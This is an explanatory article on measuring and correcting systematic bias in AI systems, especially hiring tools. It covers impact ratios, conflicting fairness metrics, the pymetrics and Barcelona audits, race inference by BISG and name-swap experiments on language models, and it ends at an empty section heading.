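# Finding and correcting systematic bias in AI outputs: audit methods, causes, and the value of provenance records

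## What systematic bias is, and what records of data can show

Systematic bias in an AI system is a consistent tendency to score, rank or describe people in one group differently from people in another. Researchers have found it in commercial software that detects faces, in tools that predict reoffending and in filters that rate online comments as toxic. The natural way to correct it is to measure the difference, find where it arose as the system was being made, change something there, and measure again. Since about 2018, some researchers have also pressed developers to keep written records of where their training data came from and what they did to it, hoping that such records will make this work easier.

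Suppose a company uses a model to screen job applications. Over a year 1,000 people from group A apply, and the model passes 400 of them to the next round. From group B 500 people apply, and it passes 140. The selection rate, meaning the share of a group's members who receive the favourable output, is 40% for group A and 28% for group B. The gap of 12 percentage points is a group disparity: a measured difference between groups in a system's outputs or errors. (US employment guidance works with the ratio of the two rates, the impact ratio, which is 0.70 here.)

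Any selection will show some gap by luck alone. The model passed 540 of the 1,500 applicants, or 36%. If the company had picked 540 applicants at random, group B would have received about 180 places, and rarely more than 20 above or below that. It received 140. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, and if 1,500 similar people apply next year, the company should expect a gap in the same direction. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2022), makes the same distinction: random error may distort any one result but balances out on average, whereas bias does not.

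More data can correct for random error but not for systematic bias. If managers rated group B half a point lower for the same work, ten times as many ratings would only teach the model that half-point gap more precisely. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, point out that when measurement merely adds random noise, a model with enough data ends up the same as one trained on accurate measurements. This is true of noise in the answers a model learns from, such as a manager's numerical rating, but not of noise in an input such as a test score, which weakens the model's estimate of that input's effect however large the dataset.

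Bias in the statistical sense also presupposes a right answer. NIST's lexicon entry *bias (statistical)* defines it as a systematic tendency of measurements to fall above or below their true values, and adds that it can occur without prejudice or discriminatory intent. For the screening model, the true value would be how well each applicant would have done the job, and nobody will ever learn that about the 960 people it turned away. The count of 140 out of 500 could mean that the applicants from group B had less relevant experience that year, or that the model undervalued the experience they had.

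A disparity alone does not establish unlawful discrimination. US courts, according to NIST, generally recognise two forms. Disparate treatment means treating a person less favourably because of a protected trait such as race or sex, and disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a group. A disparate impact claim can start from figures like 40% and 28%, but no single test determines whether such a gap is unlawful. For instance, federal appeals courts disagree on whether a plaintiff must show that the gap is large enough to matter in practice as well as too large to attribute to chance. Equal figures would not rule out a violation either. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an applicant can complain that an assessment screened her out because of her disability, and a company that had closed every gap between groups might still owe her an accommodation.

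Two federal agencies have been moving away from such figures. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that in August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission gave up discrimination cases based on disparate impact, arguing that cases without specific discriminatory intent exceed its authority. In October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the White House was reviewing the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring. Hiring discrimination claims can still proceed in court. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss such claims against Workday, which sells human-resources software, though the ruling does not decide whether they are true. None of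 these legal developments changes the screening company's two selection rates.

### Where skew can enter

Each choice made in building a model can introduce skew. The company starts by collecting data, say its own past applications. If few of them came from group B, the model will have too few examples to predict well for that group. Suresh and Guttag note that this can happen even when the sample is representative, if the group is a small part of the population. Their example of an unrepresentative sample is ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs for training image classifiers. About 45% of the photographs came from the United States and 1% from China, and a classifier trained on them did worse at recognising some subjects, such as bridegrooms in pictures from Pakistan or India.

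Next, somebody labels the data by attaching to each example the answer the model should learn to give. Managers' past ratings are the obvious labels for a hiring model, but if managers underrated group B, the model will learn to do so too (label bias). Choosing the objective, which is what the model should predict or maximise, is a separate decision that people often make without noticing. A company could use high ratings, two years in the post or good first-year sales to identify good employees. If it picks only one of these, it ignores merits that the others would have measured, and those merits may be more common in one group than in another.

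Training a single model for everyone assumes that each input means the same thing in every group. This isn't true of HbA1c, the blood measure doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Its levels differ in complex ways across ethnicities and genders, so a single model of diabetic complications may suit no group well, even if the data includes equal numbers from each.

The trained model gives every applicant a score, and the company sets a threshold above which an applicant goes through. Moving the threshold changes both groups' selection rates, and usually the gap between them, without changing the model. A recruiter who then overrides low scores for some applicants but not others adds her own skew. In criminal justice, courts have used scores meant to predict reoffending to help decide the length of a sentence, although nobody had built or tested the scores for that purpose.

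Testing can hide a skew that arose earlier. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% of those in IJB-A, two collections that developers used to compare face-analysis products. A product could therefore fail badly on those women with little effect on its overall score. Even accurate data may be unwelcome as a guide to what a system should produce. In 2018, women were 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies. Suresh and Guttag rightly leave it to the people affected to judge whether an image search for "CEO" should return 5% women.

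### Language models

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is trained differently. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next fragment of a word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is whatever fragment comes next, and the model learns what the writers habitually said about nurses, immigrants or old people along with their grammar. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests with good replies, and can teach the model the habits of whoever wrote the replies. In preference training, people or another model compare alternative replies and mark the better one, and the developer trains the model towards the kind they favour, so it also picks up the judges' tastes.

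*LLM Bias*, a guide from the UK government, attributes bias mainly to the training text. Some groups appear in it more often than others, certain regions dominate, and internet sources often contain unmoderated or hateful material. The guide describes the resulting bias as unavoidable, with systematic patterns that no one can filter out like random errors. It lists fine-tuning and preference training among the remedies, so these stages can reduce bias as well as introduce it. It also warns that readers may trust an automated answer because it looks objective, and that biased outputs can become training data for later models.

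An employer who buys such a language model to read applications did not see any of this happen, and so depends on what the developer wrote down. The screening company could at least ask its own managers how they decided on their ratings.

### Audits and records

An audit is a structured check of how a system treats people. The developer, the company that uses the system, or an outsider can carry it out. An outcome audit compares the real outputs that different groups received. It would contain an entry such as "group B: 500 applicants, 140 selected, selection rate 28%", which the auditor can write without knowing how the developer built the model.

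A provenance record lists where data came from, who made it and under what terms. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) give a long example for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 news photographs that researchers, most of them at the University of Massachusetts, released in 2007 for face recognition research. Its provenance record would include the facts that the pictures came from an older database, Faces in the Wild, which Tamara Berg gathered at Berkeley by crawling news articles with software, and that nobody explicitly informed the people in them. Gebru and colleagues chose this dataset largely because its makers had documented it so well, so a typical record is likely to be less detailed.

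Lineage is the part of a provenance record that lists the steps by which people transformed and used the data. Labeled Faces in the Wild has seven, including removing duplicates, taking each person's name from the news caption and cropping the faces. In the second step, the makers ran the Viola-Jones face detector, in OpenCV version 1.0.0, with a scale factor of 1.2. Any face the detector missed was left out of the dataset. If it missed some kinds of face more often than others, it introduced a skew before anyone had counted men and women. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, extend lineage to cover how data is used in decisions. Their "decision–action lineage" is an auditable chain that runs from source data through inference and recommendation to an action and its effects. Such a chain would link the 140 selections to the data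 behind them.

A datasheet is a document in which a dataset's makers answer set questions about it. Gebru and colleagues took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics. They grouped their questions under motivation, composition, collection, processing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. One question is which subpopulations the data contain. The datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild lists 77.5% male and 83.5% White, figures from a study done after the dataset's release, in which crowd workers judged age, gender and race from the pictures. Datasheets overlap with provenance records but do not replace them. Gebru and colleagues say they do not intend datasheets to track provenance or versions, or to prove what a dataset contains.

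A model card describes the trained model instead. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- or two-page document explaining what a model is for and how well it performs, with results for separate groups and for combinations such as older men. Their sample card, for a smile detector, shows a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups, meaning that the detector is wrong more often when it labels an older man as smiling. The card also has a section on training data, but Mitchell and colleagues concede that developers may be unable to fill it in. For proprietary data, they ask only for basic details, such as how the groups are distributed.

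Model cards have another weakness when they describe language models. *Position* (2026) argues that fairness failure in generative models is an evaluation problem. It compares several kinds of documentation and finds that model cards rarely report how results vary with the random seed or with decoding settings (the rules for picking each next word). Two accurate cards for the same model could therefore show different gaps between the same groups.

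### Noticing, locating and fixing

Gebru and colleagues write that datasheets could mitigate unwanted biases in machine learning. This combines three claims that need different evidence: that a record helps people notice a problem, that it helps them find the source, and that it helps them fix it.

To support the claim that records help people notice bias, a study would have to show that people with the record catch a skew they would otherwise miss or catch too late. The claim is plausible, since anyone can read "77.5% male" before training a model on the pictures. But people may not act on a figure they read, or even on one they wrote. The datasheet asks whether anything in a dataset's composition or collection might lead to unfair treatment in later uses. For Labeled Faces in the Wild, Gebru and colleagues answered that there was minimal risk of harm because the data were already public,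 although they note elsewhere on the same sheet that many groups have few images. People can also discover bias without records, by using a model. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the systematic errors known by 2018 came to light only after the models were in use, when the people harmed by them reported them. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found without a datasheet that commercial face recognition failed to detect her own face.

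Outputs alone cannot locate the source of a bias. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague whose hiring model seldom predicts that women are suitable also collects more examples of women, but his model doesn't change. His labels are ratings that people assigned, and the new ratings have the same bias as the old ones. In Suresh and Guttag's formal version, one function, *s*, draws a sample from the population, and two others, *r* and *t*, turn people's real traits and real outcomes into the recorded features and labels. Collecting more data changes *s* but not *r* or *t*. A provenance record that named the raters and described their instructions would have given the colleague reason to examine *t*. To prove that the raters were unfair, he would still need an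 independent measure of how good the candidates were.

To fix the bias, the screening company would have to replace its labels, retrain the model or move the threshold, then count again to see whether the gap between 28% and 40% had shrunk. A study of whether records help with this would compare disparities before and after, ideally between teams that had a record and teams that did not. Adoption is much weaker evidence. Gebru and colleagues reported by 2020 that Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun to pilot datasheets internally, which shows that large companies will try filling them in. They do not claim that datasheets are a complete solution. Identifying an unwanted bias often requires demographic labels that a dataset's makers do not have and, if they scraped the data from websites, may have no way to get.

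## Comparing the outcomes of different groups

In an outcome audit, the auditor first has to choose the decision to study, the groups, the unit to count, the measure and the statistical test. For the screening company, the decision might be whether the model passes an application to the next round. The gap could be larger or smaller if the auditor studied job offers instead, because recruiters make further decisions after the model screens applications. The groups could be men and women, or narrower groups such as women over 50.

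It is easy to overlook the choice of unit, such as applications or people. Someone who applies ten times and fails each time adds ten failures to a count of applications but one to a count of people, and ten results for one person provide less information about a group than ten results for ten people. An auditor should settle the unit and the groupings before seeing the results, because anyone who tries enough groupings will eventually find a gap or a way to make one disappear.

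### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The screening company's selection rates of 40% and 28% gave an impact ratio of 0.70. US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as large enough to matter in practice, hence the nickname "four-fifths rule". To count as adverse impact, the gap must also be too large to put down to luck. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use the usual test for comparing two proportions:

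z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups together. For the company, p is 0.36 and the denominator is 0.0263, so z is 0.12 / 0.0263, or about 4.6. Luck alone produces a z of 1.96 or more, in either direction, 5% of the time, and a z of 4.6 or more about once in 200,000 times.

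The two conditions guard against different mistakes. If the company had received a tenth as many applications and passed 40 of 100 in one group and 14 of 50 in the other, the ratio would still be 0.70, but z would be only 1.4. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49% would give a z of about 4.5, although the ratio would be 0.98 and few people would call the difference important.

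The 0.8 threshold is a convention, and the ratio depends on counting successes rather than failures. If a model passed 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio would be 0.92, yet people in the second group would be five times as likely to be rejected. The rule's legal standing is also uncertain. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) aimed to finish rescinding part of the guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, though other agencies could keep applying them. Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a disparate impact case headed to the Supreme Court could affect employment law. An auditor can still use the ratio as a benchmark, as auditors outside the United States do.

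### Why the measures cannot all agree

Selection rates don't measure whether the applicants could do the job. Other measures compare the model's decisions with whether the applicants turned out to be suitable. The true positive rate is the share of suitable people whom the model passes. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people whom it passes. A model is calibrated across groups if a given score means the same in each group. For example, 80% of the people who score 0.8 turn out to be suitable, whichever group they belong to.

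A model generally can't equalise all of these if the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of suitable people. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants from group A would do the job well, but only 32 of 100 from group B. The model gives everyone a score of either 0.8 or 0.2, and the company passes those who score 0.8. In group A, 50 people score 0.8, of whom 40 are suitable, and 50 score 0.2, of whom 10 are suitable. In group B, 20 people score 0.8, of whom 16 are suitable, and 80 score 0.2, of whom 16 are suitable. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, since 80% of the people who score 0.8 and 20% of those who score 0.2 are suitable. But the company passes 80% of the suitable people in group A and only 50% of those in group B.

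The company could treat group B differently to close that gap. The table's third column shows the results if it matches group A's error rates as closely as possible with whole numbers of people. The fourth column shows the results if it passes 50 people from group B, including every suitable one, which would require perfect foresight.

| | Group A | Group B, calibrated | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal selection rate |
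|---|---|---|---|---|
| People passed | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| True positive rate | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) | 26 of 32 (81%) | 32 of 32 (100%) |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) | 14 of 68 (21%) | 18 of 68 (26%) |
| Suitable share of those passed | 80% | 80% | 65% | 64% |

Each column for group B matches group A on something and misses on something else. This follows from the definitions. If b is the base rate and v is the suitable share of those passed, then

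false positive rate = true positive rate × b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v

For group A this gives 0.8 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.2. If two groups have the same true positive rate and the same v but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, regardless of the data or engineering, unless the model never passes an unsuitable person.

Somebody therefore has to decide which mistakes matter most. A judge needs a reoffending score to mean the same thing for every defendant, whereas a defendant who would not reoffend cares more about the chance of wrongly getting a high score. In hiring, the available data often determine which measure can be used. The screening company cannot calculate a true positive rate because it doesn't know how the people it rejected would have performed. It can rate the people it hires, but if those ratings are biased, a model can have equal error rates against them and still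 be unfair. The main advantage of selection rates is that they can be compared without any performance data.

### What pooling hides

An auditor who pools results across jobs can miss a gap in each job, and a group's higher pass rate for one job does not help its members who apply for another. Suppose that 200 people from each group apply for each of two jobs. For job 1 the model passes 100 people from group A and 130 from group B. For job 2 it passes 100 from group A and 70 from group B. Both groups have 200 successes from 400 applications, so the pooled impact ratio is 1.0. Calculated separately, the ratio is 0.77 for job 1, where group A has the lower pass rate, and 0.70 for job 2, where group B has the lower pass rate and z is about 3.0.

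Pooling results across jobs can also create a gap between groups when there is none within each job. Suppose the model passes 60% of each group's applicants for job 1 and 20% for job 2. Each group has 400 applicants, but 300 from group A apply for job 1 and only 100 from group B do, with the rest applying for job 2. The pooled selection rates are then 50% for group A and 30% for group B, a ratio of 0.60.

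Bommasani and colleagues found that pooling had hidden gaps between groups in the records of pymetrics, a company that sold hiring algorithms to employers. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average 58% of applicants. The rest had little chance because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for anyone to read.

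The games included no questions about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it made. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold, and an earlier study by pymetrics researchers had also reported aggregate figures that passed. Bommasani and colleagues argue that combining positions is wrong because the US guidelines judge each job separately. They repeated the test for every position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race.

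| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact, before correction | 136 | 75 | 46 | 17 |
| Positions with adverse impact, after correction | 82 | 47 | 6 | 4 |
| Share of the group's applications that went to the corrected set | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |

Black applicants sent 39,986 applications, more than a quarter of their total, to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. If the models had recommended people for these positions at the most selected group's rate, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward. The affected share of applications is much larger than the affected share of positions, which is 10.6% for Black applicants. One likely reason is that the test detects a gap more easily where many people apply,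 so it may have missed gaps in some positions with fewer applicants.

The correction in the table accounts for the number of tests. A test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time would flag about 39 of 772 positions even if every model treated the groups alike, though the four-fifths condition would remove some of these. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the positions from the smallest p-value to the largest. The p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large. With 772 tests, the first p-value must be no more than 0.05/772, the second no more than 2 × 0.05/772, and so on. The auditor finds the last position that meets its limit, and flags it and every position above it. On average, no more than 5% of the flags should then be false. The procedure removed 40 of the 46 flags for Hispanic applicants but left most of those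 for Black and Asian applicants. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much in law, because the EEOC could investigate a single employer.

Race was missing for about 60% of applicants, because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for it and applicants decided whether to answer. Bommasani and colleagues didn't guess the missing answers, and had no names to guess from. They expect their results to understate the problem, because applicants whose race wasn't recorded also applied to the flagged positions, and the researchers had to leave out positions with fewer than 30 known answers. This is convincing for the counts of people and positions, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction if people who state their race do better or worse than those who don't.

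Counted by person, 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of the flagged positions. This is easy to confuse with the 26% figure, which Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports as a share of applicants. Counting by person also revealed a pattern that comparing groups would not show. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, more than if the models had decided independently. Since pymetrics reused the same game results for 330 days, one poor performance could count against someone at several employers. Bommasani and colleagues also looked at an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The rate of total rejection in that experiment was close to what independent decisions would produce.

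None of these results shows that anyone broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were, and could not tell whether a less skewed model would have worked as well for the employers. They also caution that other kinds of screening, such as scoring CVs, may behave differently. Despite these limits, their advice that auditors should measure adverse impact separately for each position still holds. That advice may conflict with the official guidance on New York City's audit law, because the guidance's worked example seems to combine positions and even employers.

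### An employment agency in Barcelona

Separating the jobs may still not be enough if several people and programs handle each application. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment service, using about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Galdón-Clavell, who works for the audit firm Eticas, divides the process into seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, which returns the matching profiles. The analyst reviews them and draws up a shortlist, and the employer interviews candidates and chooses one.

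Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a statistically insignificant difference that implies an impact ratio of about 0.93. An auditor who compared only registrations and hires would have found nothing to report. Separating the vacancies by pay, however, shows that analysts shortlisted women at a lower rate than men for better-paid jobs. For jobs paying less than €15,000, the rates were almost the same. For jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, they were 7.43% for women and 9.45% for men, a ratio of 0.79. Above €24,000, the ratio was 0.83. The ratio was 0.76 for full-time jobs, while for part-time jobs analysts shortlisted women at a slightly higher rate than men.

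Women's profiles also went to lower-paid vacancies. The average minimum salary was €16,492 for women and €17,639 for men. Women had the lower figure in 15 of 20 sectors, so differences in field don't fully explain the gap. By age, shortlisting rates differed most among candidates aged 46 to 55, at 10.4% for women and 13.3% for men.

The overall parity in hiring is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agency doesn't systematically collect what happens after it sends a shortlist. The data also omit qualifications, skills and work experience. Galdón-Clavell therefore cannot say whether the women and men who matched the better-paid vacancies were equally qualified, and she presents the gaps as evidence of different outcomes, not of their causes.

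The gap in better-paid jobs could have come from the candidates, the platform or the analysts. She had no way to tell which, because nobody recorded which keywords the analysts chose, whether they used the platform's filters for sex and age, or which candidates a search left out. The vendor also did not reveal how its matching works. If the agency had logged its searches, an auditor could have rerun one with a single keyword changed and counted the women in the results.

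A record of how the data reached the auditor would have helped too. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force but are absent from the data. Galdón-Clavell suggests that they may never have registered, that searches or employers' requirements may have excluded them, or that somebody may have removed them while cleaning the dataset. If they were removed during cleaning, the agency might have served older people perfectly well. One line in a record of the data's lineage could have confirmed or ruled out that explanation.

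Some of the audit's counts are hard to reconcile. Galdón-Clavell reports that 24% of records lack gender, yet she gives more than 240,000 entries each for women and men, which would account for nearly all of the 497,000 records. She also counts 242 candidates from outside the European Union and says that the agency forwarded 0.077% of them to employers, which would be less than one person. She calls the results by origin indicative only, and it's safer not to rely on them.

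### Missing group data

Auditors often have no demographic data because the law discourages collecting it. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) gives the example of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which restricted lenders from collecting such data so that they could not use it to discriminate. When questions are voluntary, people who fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer. Data about employees in the United States may soon become scarcer too. The EEOC voted 2–1 in December 2026 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race and sex every year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

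An auditor can calculate how much the missing answers could change the result. Suppose that 300 more people had applied to the screening company without stating a group, and that the model passed 90 of them. If all 90 belonged to group A and the 210 rejected people all belonged to group B, the impact ratio would fall from 0.70 to 0.44. If the 90 belonged to group B and the 210 to group A, group B would have the higher selection rate. Neither extreme is plausible, but the gap between them shows how much an audit depends on assumptions when a sixth of the answers are missing, and it depends on them even more when 60% are missing.

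A milder check is to analyse the data twice, once with "unknown" as a separate category and once without the people in that category. The company Anterior did this for its own system, which handles requests for health insurers to approve treatment in advance. According to *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), the results for sex, age and socioeconomic status hardly changed, but those for race became less certain because too few cases remained. It is reassuring when the two analyses agree, but this doesn't prove that the people with missing data resemble the rest.

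### Guessing who belongs to which group

When data on race is missing, US auditors often infer it from names and addresses. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and that a given neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans. For someone with that surname who lives there, BISG multiplies 0.4 by 3 to get 1.2 for Black, and 0.6 by 1 to get 0.6 for White. It then estimates the probability that the person is Black as 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6), or 67%.

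This assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a racial group. The assumption fails when relatives who share a name live close together, and when the racial categories are broad. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) offers a partial remedy by adding data from voter files on where each surname is common.

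Even accurate probabilities of each applicant's race can give the wrong disparity. Suppose 200 applicants live in one neighbourhood, 100 with surname X and 100 with surname Y. Of those named X, 80 are Black and 20 are White; of those named Y, 20 are Black and 80 are White. A model passes 40% of the Black applicants and 80% of the White ones, so 48 people named X and 72 named Y pass. An auditor who knows only the names counts each X as 0.8 of a Black person and 0.2 of a White person, and each Y as the reverse. The estimated selection rates are then 52.8% for Black applicants and 67.2% for White applicants. The estimated gap is 14.4 points, while the true gap is 40, because the weighting counts some of the White applicants' passes as Black applicants' passes.

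McCartan and colleagues found the same shrinkage in North Carolina, where voters state their race when they register. The true gap between Black and White voters in registration as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points, but the most common BISG method estimated it at 24.1. Their own method estimated it at 48.5. It assumes that, among people of the same race in the same place, surname has no bearing on the outcome. In the invented neighbourhood, 0.8 times the Black rate plus 0.2 times the White rate must then equal 48%, while 0.2 times the Black rate plus 0.8 times the White rate must equal 72%. The only solution is a Black rate of 40% and a White rate of 80%, which are the true rates. A recruiter who reacts to names would break the assumption, so the method is better suited to auditing a model that never sees names than to auditing a person who reads CVs.

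Inferred race can also make a gap look too large. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters to the average car insurance premium for their postal area, age and gender. Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than White voters when race was self-reported, and $3.42 higher when it was inferred from first name, surname and address. The method labelled about a third of Black voters as White, and this mixing alone would have reduced the difference to $1.71. But the errors also varied with each area's racial composition and wealth, as did the premiums, and this more than offset the reduction.

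An auditor therefore can't assume that inferred race gives a conservative estimate. Keeping the probabilities helps more than assigning each person to the most likely group. In a test on US census data, *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) found that such assignment lost more than half of the information about one pattern of racial disparity and about a tenth for another. Reporting the full range of disparities that the data allow is safer still, an approach that Xin and colleagues trace to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019). If the auditor can get stated race for even some of the people, comparing it with inferred race would show the direction of the errors.

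### Small groups

Comparisons between small groups are unreliable even when everyone's group membership is known. Suppose an auditor compares ten groups of 25 applicants, and the model's true selection rate is 36% for all of them. Each observed rate will typically differ from 36% by about 10 percentage points, and the highest and lowest of the ten will on average be nearly 30 points apart. The model would appear to fail the four-fifths rule badly even though it treats all the groups the same.

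*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the common ways of summarising differences across many groups share this fault. For the variance, which measures how widely the groups' results spread, the expected result is the true variance plus the average variance due to sampling. An auditor can estimate the second part and subtract it. Many auditors would then measure the remaining uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the data and recalculating. This resampling adds more noise, so Lum and colleagues subtract a second term to correct for it. When they applied this method to a standard income dataset, differences that had looked statistically significant no longer were.

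The same effect may have inflated one of the pymetrics results. When Bommasani and colleagues divided applicants by both race and gender, the share of Black women's applications that went to positions with adverse impact rose to 43.8%. Each group's selection rate is compared with the highest group's rate, which is more likely to be high by chance when there are more groups and they are smaller.

Many auditors leave out groups below a minimum size. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for analysing model performance, lets the user set that minimum. Lum and colleagues object that leaving out small groups can further marginalise people who are already overlooked. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes using ordinary statistical tests for large groups and Bayesian estimates for small ones. The Bayesian estimates give a range of plausible values instead of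 a yes-or-no answer.

Barcelona Activa's non-binary candidates account for only 285 entries. Analysts shortlisted 3.5% of these, or about 10, compared with 11.9% of men's entries. Allowing for chance, the underlying rate for non-binary candidates could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 6%, so the direction of the gap is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. This range assumes the entries are independent, and it would be wider if they came from, say, 20 people who each matched many vacancies.

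## Testing a model with matched inputs

The screening company's outcome audit found that its model passed 40% of group A and 28% of group B. The audit could not show whether an applicant from group B would have done better with a different name on the same application. An auditor can test this with a correspondence experiment, by copying an application, changing only a signal of group membership, such as the name, and comparing the model's outputs.

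Economists first ran such experiments on employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the best-known one, from 2004. Two researchers answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs, and CVs with names common among White Americans got 50% more callbacks than CVs with names common among Black Americans. An employer who receives several copies of one CV may become suspicious, but a language model can read each copy in a new session with no memory of the others, so the auditor can show it every version of every application.

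### From one application to an average effect

To test its own model, the company would draw a few hundred past applications at random. It would delete details that might contradict a new name, such as a women's college or a mention of a husband, and insert a name from one group, with matching pronouns. Each group needs a list of names, because any single name may have its own associations. Before going further, the auditor should ask the model to guess each applicant's group. If it can't, finding no difference between groups would be weak evidence that the model is unbiased.

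The auditor then submits every copy separately, with the instructions the company really uses. Language models often answer the same request differently, so the auditor either repeats each request or uses enough applications for the variation to average out. For each application, the auditor subtracts the score under a group B name from the score under a group A name. If d is that difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of applications, then

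estimated effect = average of d, with standard error s / √n

A strong application raises both scores in a matched pair, so its strength cancels out in the difference between them. The method can therefore detect smaller effects than an outcome audit of the same size.

When the model answers only yes or no, the pairs with matching answers cancel out. Gao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 24,024 pairs of invented profiles, one with a White-sounding name and one with a Black-sounding name. In 953 pairs the model advanced only the White-named profile, and in 443 only the Black-named one. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If names made no difference, each of the 1,396 disagreements would be like the toss of a coin, and the count on either side would rarely stray more than 37 from 698. (This is the idea behind McNemar's test, the usual one for paired yes-or-no answers.)

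Eight versions of one CV give an auditor less information than CVs from eight separate applicants would. Gao and colleagues used four pairs for each job posting, so they resampled whole postings to calculate the margin of error. The margin was about 0.3 points either way, almost the same as if the pairs had been independent.

### What the comparison misses

Since the copies differ only in the signal, the signal caused any average difference in the model's outputs beyond chance. The auditor doesn't need data on how well people did the job, and doesn't have to guess anyone's race, because the auditor assigned it.

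The method can't detect skew that enters through the rest of the document. Suppose a model ignores names completely but passes 40% of CVs without a career break and 20% of those with one. If 10% of men's CVs and 30% of women's have a break, the model passes 38% of men and 34% of women. Swapping the names on these CVs changes nothing, so the experiment would show no effect. The career break acts as a proxy for gender, and real CVs contain many proxies, some of them subtle. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, cite research showing that women more often write words like "volunteered" and men words like "competed". Dialect can also be a proxy. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), models have made racist decisions from dialect alone.

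The experiment also doesn't reflect who actually applies. Every application appears equally often under each group's names, so the two sets of copies are equally qualified by design, whether or not the real applicants are. A model could favour group B's names slightly while passing far fewer of that group's members for other reasons. The company needs the outcome audit to measure that gap and the correspondence experiment to learn whether names contribute to it.

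### Teaching applications in Texas

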